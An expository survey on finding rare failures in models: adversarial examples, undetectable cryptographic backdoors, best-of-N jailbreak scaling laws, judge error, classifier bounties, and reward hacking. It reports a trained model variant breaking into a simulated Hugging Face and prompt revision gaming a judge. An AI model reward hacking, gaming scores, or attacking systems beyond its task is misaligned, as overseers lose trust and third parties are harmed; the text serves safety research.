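Gradients give much more feedback than a yes or no. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved how far a single step can go in a network with random weights. The network has k hidden units and turns an input x, a list of n numbers, into a single score:

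f(x) = (1/√k) × the sum over all units of a × ψ(w·x).

Each unit has its own random weights w and a random sign a, and ψ is a fixed activation function. The label is the sign of the score.

The inputs have length √n. With high probability, the size of the score and the length of its gradient are then both roughly 1. If the gradient stayed constant, a step of length about 1 in the right direction would take the score past zero. That step is only 1/√n of the input's length, or 0.26% for a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture.

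The main part of the proof shows that the gradient stays nearly constant. For smooth activations, it changes by at most about 1/√n per unit of distance, ignoring logarithmic factors. The network is therefore almost linear over the short distance that matters to an attacker, though it may be complicated over longer distances. This supports the view of Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are too linear.

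For smooth activations, the theorem covers networks of nearly any width less than exponential in n. For ReLU, a common activation that replaces negative numbers with zero, the network needs at least about n × (ln n)² units. Bubeck and colleagues add that an attacker can use the same direction for different inputs against a ReLU network.

By comparison, a random change of the same length would alter the score by only about 1/√n. For the colour picture, that would flip the label of about one input in 1,200, again ignoring constants. An attacker who sees scores but not weights could still estimate the gradient by changing one input number at a time, which would take 150,529 runs of the network per picture.

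The theorem is about how much computation a search takes, not about rare failures, because a random network has no right answers and each label covers about half of the inputs. Bubeck and colleagues also note that networks adversarially trained against one-step attacks became somewhat robust to them, but attacks with several steps still succeeded.

Later work covered more kinds of network. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved that one small step flips the label in two-layer networks with a wider range of activations. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, proved that adversarial examples also exist in convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. But Daniely gives no algorithm for finding them, so the paper doesn't show that one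 step is enough. The guaranteed distance to an adversarial example also shrinks only as the number of values at each position grows. A colour picture has three values per pixel, too few for the theorem to guarantee anything.

### Failures that exist but cannot be found

Cryptography can make a nearby failure practically impossible to find. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) builds such a case from digital signatures. A signature is a short string that only the holder of a private key can produce for a message, but that anyone can check with the matching public key.

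An ordinary image classifier that has adversarial examples can be modified to require a signature with each picture. The new classifier checks the signature first. If it doesn't match the picture, the classifier reports tampering, and otherwise it gives its usual label. An attacker who alters the picture now needs a new signature to match. One exists, and because signatures are short, replacing the old one is only a small change to the input. The adversarial example is therefore still nearby, but finding it requires forging a signature. Trying every possible 256-bit signature would take about 10^77 attempts.

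This version needs someone to keep the private key secret. In the full construction, every picture comes with its own new pair of keys, and the public key is part of the input. An attacker might try to replace that key, so Garg and colleagues store it in an error-correcting code, which spreads it over so many bits that replacing it would require a large change to the input. They also built a task with two labels in which the classifier never reports tampering. An efficient attacker almost never fools this classifier, but one with unlimited computing power can make it wrong about half the time.

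These tasks don't contradict Etesami and colleagues' algorithm, because a signature depends on the rest of the input, so the parts are not independent. They are also artificial. The underlying image classifier is as fragile as before, and the guarantee covers only an attacker who starts from an input that someone else signed. It would not cover people who write their own prompts to a chatbot, because they could sign those prompts too. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational difficulty can protect practical tasks such as image recognition.

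They also proved a partial converse. If the inputs are easy to sample and attackers with unlimited computing power do better than efficient ones, then it must be possible to generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution, but one that no efficient algorithm can find. This kind of protection therefore requires problems that are hard in typical cases, not just in the worst case.

### A trigger that only one person can use

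The same tool can be used against the people testing a model. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that when a company pays an outsider to train its classifier, a dishonest trainer can give any model a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model answer as the trainer wants.

The altered model checks whether certain parts of the input form a valid signature of the rest. If they don't, it answers exactly as the original model would. The trainer has the private key and can give any input a valid signature by changing it slightly. Anyone else would have to forge one. If a random input had a 2^-128 chance of carrying a valid signature, the first accidental trigger would come after about 10^27 years at a billion uses a day.

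Guided search fails too, because an input with an almost correct signature gets the same answer as one with no signature. A tester with access to the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, but still couldn't produce a trigger.

Goldwasser and colleagues hid the backdoor even from testers who can see the architecture, the weights and the training data. They did this for one simpler kind of learning, which computes many random features of the input and then learns how to combine them. The trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data but chooses the random numbers with a secret pattern that looks like ordinary randomness to anyone without the key.

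Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no general test can certify that a model from an untrusted source has no hidden trigger, however much searching the test does. Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad as a description of everyday models, because both of their results require someone to plant the backdoor deliberately, and the stronger result covers learning with random features, not the usual training of large networks.

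### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

These hardness results assume that certain problems have no fast algorithm, and one well-known assumption of that kind failed in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-variable clauses can be true. It stated that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cv) steps on formulas with v variables. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, OpenAI proved this false with an algorithm whose running time is, apart from a polynomial factor,

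2^(O(v × log log v/√(log v))).

This is slightly less than exponential, but still far more than polynomial. The table shows what it means for each result.

| Result | Assumption | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm and lower bound of Etesami and colleagues | None | None |
| Gradient step of Bubeck and colleagues | None | None |
| Hidden adversarial examples of Garg and colleagues | One-way functions, exponentially hard ones for very short signatures | Rules out only functions that take almost linear time to compute |
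| Backdoor in any model | Secure digital signatures | None |
| Backdoor hidden from testers with the weights | Continuous learning with errors, a problem related to lattices | None |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Ordinary one-way functions are enough for secure signatures. They require only that no polynomial-time algorithm can reverse them, and the new algorithm does not run in polynomial time. The same is true of continuous learning with errors, the task of telling data with a hidden periodic pattern from random data.

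The very short signatures of Garg and colleagues need more, because reversing the function must take exponential time. The blog post gives a bound for problems whose solutions a computer can check in T steps:

2^(O(T × (log log T)³/√(log T))).

If a function of n bits takes about n steps to compute, this bound is less than exponential in n, so the function can't be exponentially hard to reverse. If it takes n × log n steps or more, the bound is worse than trying all 2^n inputs, so the refutation doesn't rule out exponential hardness. Garg and colleagues can use any exponentially hard function, so they can still use the slower ones.

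The refutation also has no practical effect on signatures. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula that large. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods practical solvers already use.

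A practical proof that P = NP would give a fast way to find the solution to any problem whose solutions are easy to check, so signatures would become easy to forge. Garg and colleagues' converse result implies that computational difficulty could then no longer make adversarial examples hard to find in tasks of the kind they studied. P versus NP was still open in December 2026, and Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises against expecting AI to settle it soon.

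### Feedback, structure and rarity

The quadratic network on the two spheres has an estimated failure rate of about 10^-18, and it shows how feedback and structure can make even extremely rare failures easy to find. An attacker who can read the weights needs no tests, because one bad coefficient reveals a failure.

Suppose instead that the attacker sees only the network's total for each input. The total is a weighted sum of the products of pairs of input numbers, with 125,250 separate weights. The attacker can calculate all the weights from that many well-chosen inputs.

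An attacker could recover the network from yes-or-no answers alone if they knew its form and could submit inputs of any length. They would stretch or shrink an input until the label changed, which would reveal the total for that direction. Halving the search range twenty times would locate the change to about one part in a million, so about 2.5 million answers would reveal the whole network to good accuracy, roughly 400 billion times fewer than random testing would need.

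Knowing how a digital signature scheme works doesn't help an attacker forge a signature, so the whole design can be public. Every failed forgery gets the same answer, and nothing in the checking procedure shows how to produce a valid signature. If failures occur in a fraction ε of random tries, an attacker with no useful feedback and no structure to exploit needs about 1/ε tries to find one. That is practical when ε is one in a million but not when it is 10^-18. Language models are somewhere between this case and one where search is easy, because attackers can learn from the wording of a refusal and sometimes from word probabilities. Only experiments can show how much that helps.

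## How jailbreak success grows with an attacker's effort

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. The simplest way to test how an attacker's effort affects success is to repeat the same harmful request, with small random changes, until the model gives a harmful answer or the tries run out. This is blind search, so it measures how often an attacker can succeed through persistence without skill.

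### From one try to many

Suppose that one try at a particular request succeeds with probability p. If the tries are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The attack success rate at N is the share of requests for which at least one try succeeds, and its expected value is

the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over all requests.

A test with one try per request estimates only the average of p. The table shows three imaginary models for which that average is 0.1%. In the last column, p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. For half of the requests in that column, p is at most about a quarter of the average, and for a few it is far above the average.

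| Tries per request | Every request has p = 0.1% | 1% of requests have p = 10%, the rest zero | p varies widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% | 36% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1% | 65% |

The single-try rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker succeeds. A single-try rate of 0.1% is consistent with any success rate from 0.1% to 63% at 1,000 tries. For a given average p, the attacker does best when every request has the same p, because a higher p on one request adds little if repeated tries would probably succeed on it anyway. If the model instead always answers one request in 1,000 and never answers the rest, extra tries gain nothing and the success rate stays at 0.1%.

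If p is the chance that a single try succeeds on a given request, an attacker who makes N tries per request will roughly succeed on the requests with p above 1/N and fail on the others. Going from 100 to 1,000 tries adds the requests with p between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, so the distribution of p across requests determines how the success rate grows with the number of tries.

The formula also assumes that the tries differ. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a thousand repeats amount to one try. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking this by dividing the median number of distinct responses per request by N. In its main experiments, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00.

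### The power law

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, making up to 10,000 varied tries at each request. When asked each request once, unchanged, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one (0.6%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none. With varied tries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 41% of the requests harmfully within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. Within 10,000 tries, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 50% and GPT-4o reached 89%.

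Most of these successes depended on luck. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted a wording that had worked once, it worked again only about 30% of the time on average. The random changes also helped, making the success rate after 500 tries 3.5 to 22 times as high as when the request was repeated unchanged, depending on the model. Requests that were hard on one model tended to be hard on others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8, so much of the variation in p comes from the requests themselves.

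On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another known jailbreak technique succeeded on only 6.3% of requests by itself. Combining it with repeated tries cut the number of tries needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

Hughes and colleagues found that success followed a power law, meaning that for constants a and b

−ln(attack success rate at N) ≈ a × N^(−b).

The attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 41% at 100 tries and 78% at 10,000, so −ln(success rate) falls from 0.89 to 0.25. These two points give b = 0.28, which means each tenfold increase in tries roughly halves −ln(success rate). The formula then implies about 62% success at 1,000 tries and 88% at 100,000.

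They also fitted the law to the first 1,000 tries and used it to forecast the final success rates, at 10,000 tries for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for models with high final success rates.

### Why a power law might appear

A power law is surprising here because, for any single request, the chance that all N tries fail shrinks exponentially with N. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this in the data from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* and showed how the average across requests can still shrink much more slowly. A request with a 10% chance of success per try almost always succeeds within 50 tries, but one with a 0.001% chance usually still hasn't succeeded after 50,000. After many tries, only requests with a tiny chance of success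 per try are left, and they keep the average failure rate from falling quickly.

The mathematics is short. When p is small, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np). Suppose that near zero the density of p across requests is C × p^(b−1). The share of requests that still resist after N tries is then approximately

∫ C × p^(b−1) × e^(−Np) dp = C × Γ(b) × N^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant for any given b. When success is high, this share is nearly equal to −ln(attack success rate), so the power law follows. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, under mild conditions. If success follows a power law at large N, the density of p near zero must have this form. With b = 0.28, the share of requests with p below a small threshold about halves each time the threshold falls tenfold.

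This explains why success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law, an exception that Hughes and colleagues had noticed. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, every request jailbroke that model within the available tries, so no group of extremely resistant requests slowed the rise.

Extrapolation is risky because the exponent depends on the requests with the smallest chance of success per try, and a tester who makes 1,000 tries can't distinguish a chance of one in 100,000 from one in a billion. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a distribution to the chances for all requests, taking into account how many never succeeded, and calculating the curve from that. On artificial data with a known exponent, this was about ten times as accurate as drawing a line through the success rates.

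### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p follows a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. The share of requests that still resist then falls in proportion to N^(−α) when N is large. They estimate α from the number of successes per request in n tries, and predict

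attack success rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − attack success rate at n) × (n/N)^α.

If 70% of requests have succeeded after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the predicted success rate after 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.3 × 0.1^0.4, or 88%.

They tested this on the same 159 requests, with three attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline. The largest error across the twelve combinations of attack, model and judge was about 6 points.

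The baseline was easy to beat because it treats the observed share of successes as the true p. If a request has no successes in 100 tries, the baseline sets p to zero and predicts that the request will never succeed. But a request with p = 0.2% has an 82% chance of producing no successes in 100 tries and an 86% chance of producing at least one in 1,000. Fitting a power law directly, as Hughes and colleagues did, is a better comparison. Feng and colleagues' method was also more accurate than the power-law fit in the two settings where they compared the two methods.

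The results also show that testing each attack only once can mislead a developer about which is the greater threat. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first try but a higher one by the fifteenth.

### Does the curve eventually become exponential?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that the power law can give way to something much faster. In their formula, the share of requests that still resist after N tries is approximately

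C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN).

The constant μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests have a chance of being jailbroken per try that is arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest request is jailbroken on 1% of tries, μ is about 0.01, and over 1,000 tries the exponential factor makes the share of requests not yet jailbroken about 22,000 times smaller than the power law alone would.

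In experiments on Llama and OLMo models, Halder and colleagues found the slow, power-law pattern with ordinary repeated sampling and the fast, exponential pattern when they added a strong attack that raised the chance of a harmful answer. The exponential pattern was clearest in Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model. A stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law even under attack. The exponential pattern may therefore be a sign that an attack has overwhelmed a model's safety training.

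In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both the power law and this account of the crossover. Biroli's model assumes that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across requests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, the fit under the strictest labels gives a median p of about 0.12%. The value is about 1.1% for a request one standard deviation easier than the median and about 0.01% for a request one standard deviation harder. This distribution has fewer extremely small values of p than a power law would require, so the exponent keeps rising as the number of tries grows.

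The exponent here is the percentage by which the share of requests not yet jailbroken falls when the number of tries rises by 1%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, under the stricter of two automated judges, the exponent rose from 0.13 at 30 tries to 0.24 at 100 and 0.65 at 3,000. Under the formula of Hughes and colleagues, fitted to the first 100 tries, it could rise only to 0.28. At that exponent, going from 100 to 3,000 tries would cut the share by a factor of 2.6, but the measured exponents imply a factor of about 4.6.

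Biroli's forecasts were also more accurate. For this model and judge, Biroli used up to 100 varied versions of each request to predict the share of requests the model would still resist after as many as 10,000 versions. The average error was a factor of 1.07, compared with 1.6 for a power law and 1.7 for the Beta distribution of Feng and colleagues. When Biroli fitted the forecasting model to half of the requests and tested it on the other half, the average error was only a factor of 1.2. This is good evidence that the exponent was not constant in these experiments, which means a power law can make a model look safer than it is.

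Biroli argues that the crossover can come from the limited number of requests in a test. In a set of 400 requests, one has the smallest p. Once attacks have succeeded on the other 399, only that request remains, and the chance that every attempt on it fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. The curve therefore bends sharply even if the wider population of harmful requests includes much harder ones.

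Varying the size of the test set can distinguish the two explanations. If every possible request has some minimum p, adding requests should not move the crossover. If the hardest request in the set causes the crossover, adding requests should move it to a larger number of tries, since a larger set usually contains a harder request. Biroli compared random subsets of different sizes, and the crossover came at more tries in larger subsets, as the second explanation predicts.

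However, Biroli's results don't refute Halder and colleagues' findings on strong attacks. Most of Biroli's experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent a request inside the model, which users of a commercial chatbot can't do. Biroli says the theory doesn't describe attacks that improve a prompt step by step, and Halder and colleagues saw the crossover with such attacks. The five models Biroli tested had only 3 to 9 billion parameters, and only two got the full 10,000 tries. Nobody has shown which curve the strongest models of late 2026 follow.

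For a developer, how much p varies between requests may matter more than the number of tries. Biroli points out that if two models have the same typical resistance, the one with more variation between requests takes fewer tries to jailbreak on its easy requests but more on its hardest. The model that does better in a test with 100 tries could therefore do worse in a test with 100,000.

### Judges that mislabel answers

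Most of these studies rely on automated judges, whose false alarms accumulate over repeated tries just as real successes do. On the hardest requests in Biroli's experiments, one judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of answers. At that rate, 100 tries have a 76% chance of producing at least one false success.

Biroli ran two judges, Granite Guardian and one made for HarmBench, on the same answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Granite flagged 4.4% of them and the HarmBench judge flagged 0.3%. Biroli also labelled 500 answers by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts. After adjusting for how the sample was chosen, Biroli estimated that 14% of Granite's flags were right, compared with 79% for the HarmBench judge and 88% for answers that both flagged.

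On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 answers that Granite alone had flagged were harmful. For this model, the crossover under Granite came at about 100 tries, so Granite's mistakes probably determined where it appeared. A judge that wrongly flags a fixed share of safe answers gives every request a minimum p. This minimum is the condition for exponential growth in Halder and colleagues' formula, so such a judge could produce a crossover even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. Halder and colleagues used a small model, Mistral-7B, as their judge, and wrongly flagged answers could account for part of their crossover too.

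*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels, covering several attacks on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. People labelled answers that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they found only 1,437 of these answers (22%) harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers. On a balanced sample of 2,746 answers, four other judges did little better than chance.

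One judge had already flagged every answer in the sample as harmful, so the sample left out most of the plain refusals that judges easily recognise. The result therefore doesn't show that judges are useless on ordinary answers. But an attack's reported success rate depends on the flagged answers.

To correct for harmless answers wrongly flagged as harmful, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged answers that people found harmful. In one comparison, repeated random tries were the most successful attack before the correction and the least successful after it. The correction is crude because a request can have many flagged answers, and the attack succeeds if even one is harmful. If 22% of flags were right and the mistakes were independent, ten flagged answers would include a harmful one 92% of the time. Biroli's results suggest that mistakes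 cluster on particular requests, so the true chance may be much lower. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

Judges also miss harmful answers. In Biroli's hand-labelled sample, 3 of the 96 answers that both judges had passed were harmful. If the same share held for all 3.8 million such answers, the judges would have missed about 119,000 harmful ones, roughly four times as many as they correctly flagged. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only three harmful answers, but it shows that a reported single-try rate can be too low even when the reported rate at 10,000 tries is too high.

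These errors affect the main studies differently. Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged answer by hand, so false flags probably did little to inflate their success rates. False flags may even have lowered the rates, because attempts at a request stopped once an answer was flagged, and the request counted as a failure if the flag proved wrong. Feng and colleagues relied on automated judges. For random text changes against Llama-3.1-8B, success at 1,000 tries was 98% according to one judge and 88% according to the other. The judges differed by about six times the forecasts' average error, so the true rate of harmful answers is much less certain than the forecasts of a judge's verdicts.

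### What a filter does to the curve

Developers can also add safeguards outside the model, such as a classifier that reads the conversation and blocks harmful answers. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of harmful answers and is equally likely to catch each one. Then each request's p, the chance that one try succeeds, falls to a hundredth of what it was, and the attacker needs about 100 times as many tries. With this classifier added to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10,000 tries would succeed on about 41% of requests, the same as 100 tries without it.

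A real classifier can do better or worse than this. If it catches every harmful answer to a certain request, p becomes zero and more attempts don't help. If the tricks that get past the model's own training also tend to fool the classifier, it multiplies the attacker's effort by much less than a hundred.

Repeated tries can also attract attention. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because sending them harmful requests often got accounts suspended. If each try carried a 1% chance of suspension, an attacker who needed 1,000 tries would lose about ten accounts. Published success rates for N tries usually don't account for suspensions.

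Attacks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers tested two attacks of a kind that had beaten earlier classifiers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

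### Hours of expert work

For serious misuse, developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, strategies that work on most requests in a dangerous field. Once an attacker finds one, they can reuse it with little effort, so the hours needed to find it are a better measure of the attacker's effort than the number of tries per request.

Anthropic has published the largest tests of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bounty programme, run with the security company HackerOne, in which people tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper reports that no participant found a universal jailbreak that got past the classifiers in an estimated 4,720 hours of work (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate is uncertain because it relies partly on participants' own reports of their hours.

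Cunningham and colleagues later tested four versions of the classifiers with eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate checks on prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
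| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Production version, which also reads the model's activations | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The production version had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If it had been as weak as the earlier design, there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding at most one in that many attempts. The combined results for the three newer versions are better evidence of progress, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the earlier design's rate. The comparison isn't exact, because the versions protected different models, and the questions and payments changed between some tests.

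Testers found four universal jailbreaks for the earlier design, meaning attacks that got it to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. These took an average of 27 hours to find. Testers found one for the single classifier after 100 hours. They found none for the production version in an estimated 1,736 hours, although one participant found the high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours. By the rule of three, testers with the same skills could find a universal jailbreak as often as once in about 580 hours, assuming that each hour gives the same chance of success. Experts who study a system for weeks probably improve as they go, so they could need less time.

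Whether a jailbreak is found also depends on who is looking for it. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the version with two checks. But according to a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A better-equipped attacker may therefore still be able to jailbreak a system that survives a bounty programme.

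The production version refused 0.05% of real queries, compared with 0.38% for the system in *Constitutional Classifiers*. A filter can always be made safer by blocking more harmless requests, but these results suggest that Anthropic improved protection without doing so.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests of leading models since November 2023. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. At that ratio, a ten-minute job would take nearly seven hours, which would put off a casual user but not a determined group. Protection varied between companies, but the experts found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

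Defences that stop a fixed set of attacks generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

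## When a model's own optimisation reaches the failure

A persistent attacker repeats a request until one try succeeds. Developers often do something similar for ordinary reasons when they have a model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. The score may come from another model or from automatic checks, and it rarely measures exactly what the developer wants. If a bad answer scores highest, the developer keeps it, even though nobody was searching for failures.

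### Choosing the best of many answers

Suppose that each answer has a probability p of exploiting a flaw in the score, and that an exploit always beats every other answer. Choosing the best of n independent answers then gives an exploit with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each answer independently has a probability p = 10^-6 of failing, the chance of at least one failure among n = 10^6 answers is 63%. A tester who checked a thousand answers would have had a 99.9% chance of seeing no failures.

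The effect of selection can also be measured by how far it moves the model's distribution of outputs, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the original distribution and Q the new one, the KL divergence is the average of ln(Q(y)/P(y)) over outputs y drawn from Q. The unit is the nat, and a divergence of one nat means that outputs drawn from Q are about 2.7 times as likely under Q as under P, on geometric average.

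The smallest change that makes an event certain, measured by KL divergence from the original model, is to keep only the outputs that belong to the event, in their original proportions. If the event originally had probability p, each of these outputs becomes 1/p times as likely, so the KL divergence is ln(1/p). The table compares this with the number of random tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once.

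| Probability of the event | Random tests needed | Nats needed to make it certain |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6.9 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 13.8 |
| 10^-8 (the eight-digit lock) | 300 million | 18.4 |
| 10^-18 (the quadratic network) | 3 × 10^18 | 41.4 |

An event a thousand times rarer needs a thousand times as many random tests to find, but only 6.9 more nats of change in the model's outputs to produce. Nats don't measure the computing needed to make that change, which depends on the method. Choosing the best of n answers takes about 1/p answers to reach an event of probability p, so it is no faster than random testing. Feedback can produce the same change with much less computing. On the lock that clicks, each correct digit adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, and takes at most ten tries to find.

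### Garrabrant's argument

Scott Garrabrant (2018), in *Optimization Amplifies*, used this effect to argue that AI safety needs more exact reasoning than most practical problems do. The essay starts with the number 82,000, which consists only of 0s and 1s when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5. Mathematicians had not settled whether any number above 1 has this property in base 6 as well, but a rough probability estimate and a search through all numbers of up to 2,000 digits make it very unlikely that one exists. Garrabrant would accept that kind of evidence in a plan to stop an asteroid or a plague, but not for a system that optimises.

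The main example uses random draws from a standard normal distribution. A single draw has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4. (The essay's figure of 0.006% also counts draws below −4.) The largest of a million draws almost always exceeds 4. An error that is safe to ignore in a random draw can therefore decide the outcome when something selects the most extreme value.

Strong optimisation can also turn a tiny error in the goal into a completely different result. If we draw n random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one farthest from 0.499, that number is near 1 rather than 0 with probability 1 − ½ × 0.998^n. That is 51% for ten numbers, 93% for a thousand and more than 99.9999% for 10,000. If we measure distance from 0.501 instead, the number we keep is near 0 with the same probability. A tester who saw only selections from ten numbers could hardly tell the two goals apart.

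One reader objected that the puzzle undermines the essay's argument, because a number with the property either exists or doesn't, and no amount of optimisation will create one. The objection is right about systems with no failures. If a system has a few, the argument holds only if a failure scores well on the objective and the optimisation is strong enough to reach it. Garrabrant asks for the kind of understanding that engineers have of steam engines and rockets, not for certainty that a system is safe.

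### How training finds an exploit and reinforces it

Reinforcement learning samples answers from a model, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If an answer happens to score well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, training makes that answer more likely too. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to exploit such flaws instead of doing the task.

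Suppose an exploit starts with a probability of one in a million, each training step samples 10,000 answers, and each appearance of the exploit makes it ten times as likely. On average, the exploit first appears after 100 steps, again after another ten, and a third time after one more. It then appears about ten times per step. Real training is less regular, and a single appearance may have much less effect. But if a partial exploit earns some of the reward, training can find the full one sooner.

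Developers often penalise the model for moving away from its original distribution. In an idealised version of such training, the best distribution gives each answer y a probability proportional to

P(y) × e^(λs(y)),

where s(y) is the score and λ grows as the penalty weakens. If a one-in-a-million exploit scores one point more than every other answer, its probability is 0.1% at λ = 7, 55% at λ = 14 and 99.8% at λ = 20. A developer who found the exploit in one answer in a thousand might think it a small problem, and then double the optimisation pressure in the next version.

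In 2026, Anthropic ran a controlled test of whether reward hacking in training leads to worse behaviour elsewhere. It trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, then gave it a cybersecurity exercise with no honest solution. The variant could finish only by breaking into a simulated copy of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic made the break-in technically easy so that the test measured willingness more than skill. The variant attacked in 38% of runs, with an error range of 26% to 52%, while eight production models, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, never attacked.

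This is good evidence that training on exploitable tasks can cause such attacks, because the variant and the ordinary model differed mainly in that training. It doesn't show how much reward hacking contributes to failures in production models. A score of zero also doesn't rule out attacks by those models, since even 50 runs without an attack would be consistent with an attack rate of up to 6%.

### Selection, training and prompt revision compared

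Optimising a model's prompt can also produce an exploit. Some developers have a program revise the prompt repeatedly, keeping the versions that score best. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in commercial use where one such revision raised an automated judge's approval rate for the model's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's favoured vocabulary, but the model's precision at finding defects, its actual task, did not change.

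Wahi compares the three routes exactly in a small artificial example. A model has five possible outputs, a to e, each with a true quality and a score between 0 and 1. The score is flawed on the rare outputs. Output e has a probability of 0.5% and a true quality of only 0.1, but it gets the top score of 1. The table, calculated from Wahi's numbers, shows what happens when a developer keeps the highest-scoring of n sampled outputs.

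| n | Average score | Average true quality | Chance of output e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 99% |

Selection more than doubles the true quality at first, then eliminates the gain, while the score keeps rising. Under a formula that stands in for training, quality follows a similar path, peaking at 0.67 and falling to 0.40 at λ = 20. The stand-in for prompt revision can shift the outputs in only one direction and by a limited amount. It can't concentrate them fully on output e, so quality ends at 0.60.

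Prompt revision can still be unsafe. When Wahi moved the flaw to output a, which already has a probability of 50%, prompt revision reduced the true quality to 0.04. The damage depended on both where the flaw was and how far each method could move the outputs. The example doesn't show how often real systems fail in these ways, since it involves no language model. Wahi also cites experiments by Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning was better at discovering loopholes than methods that left the weights unchanged.

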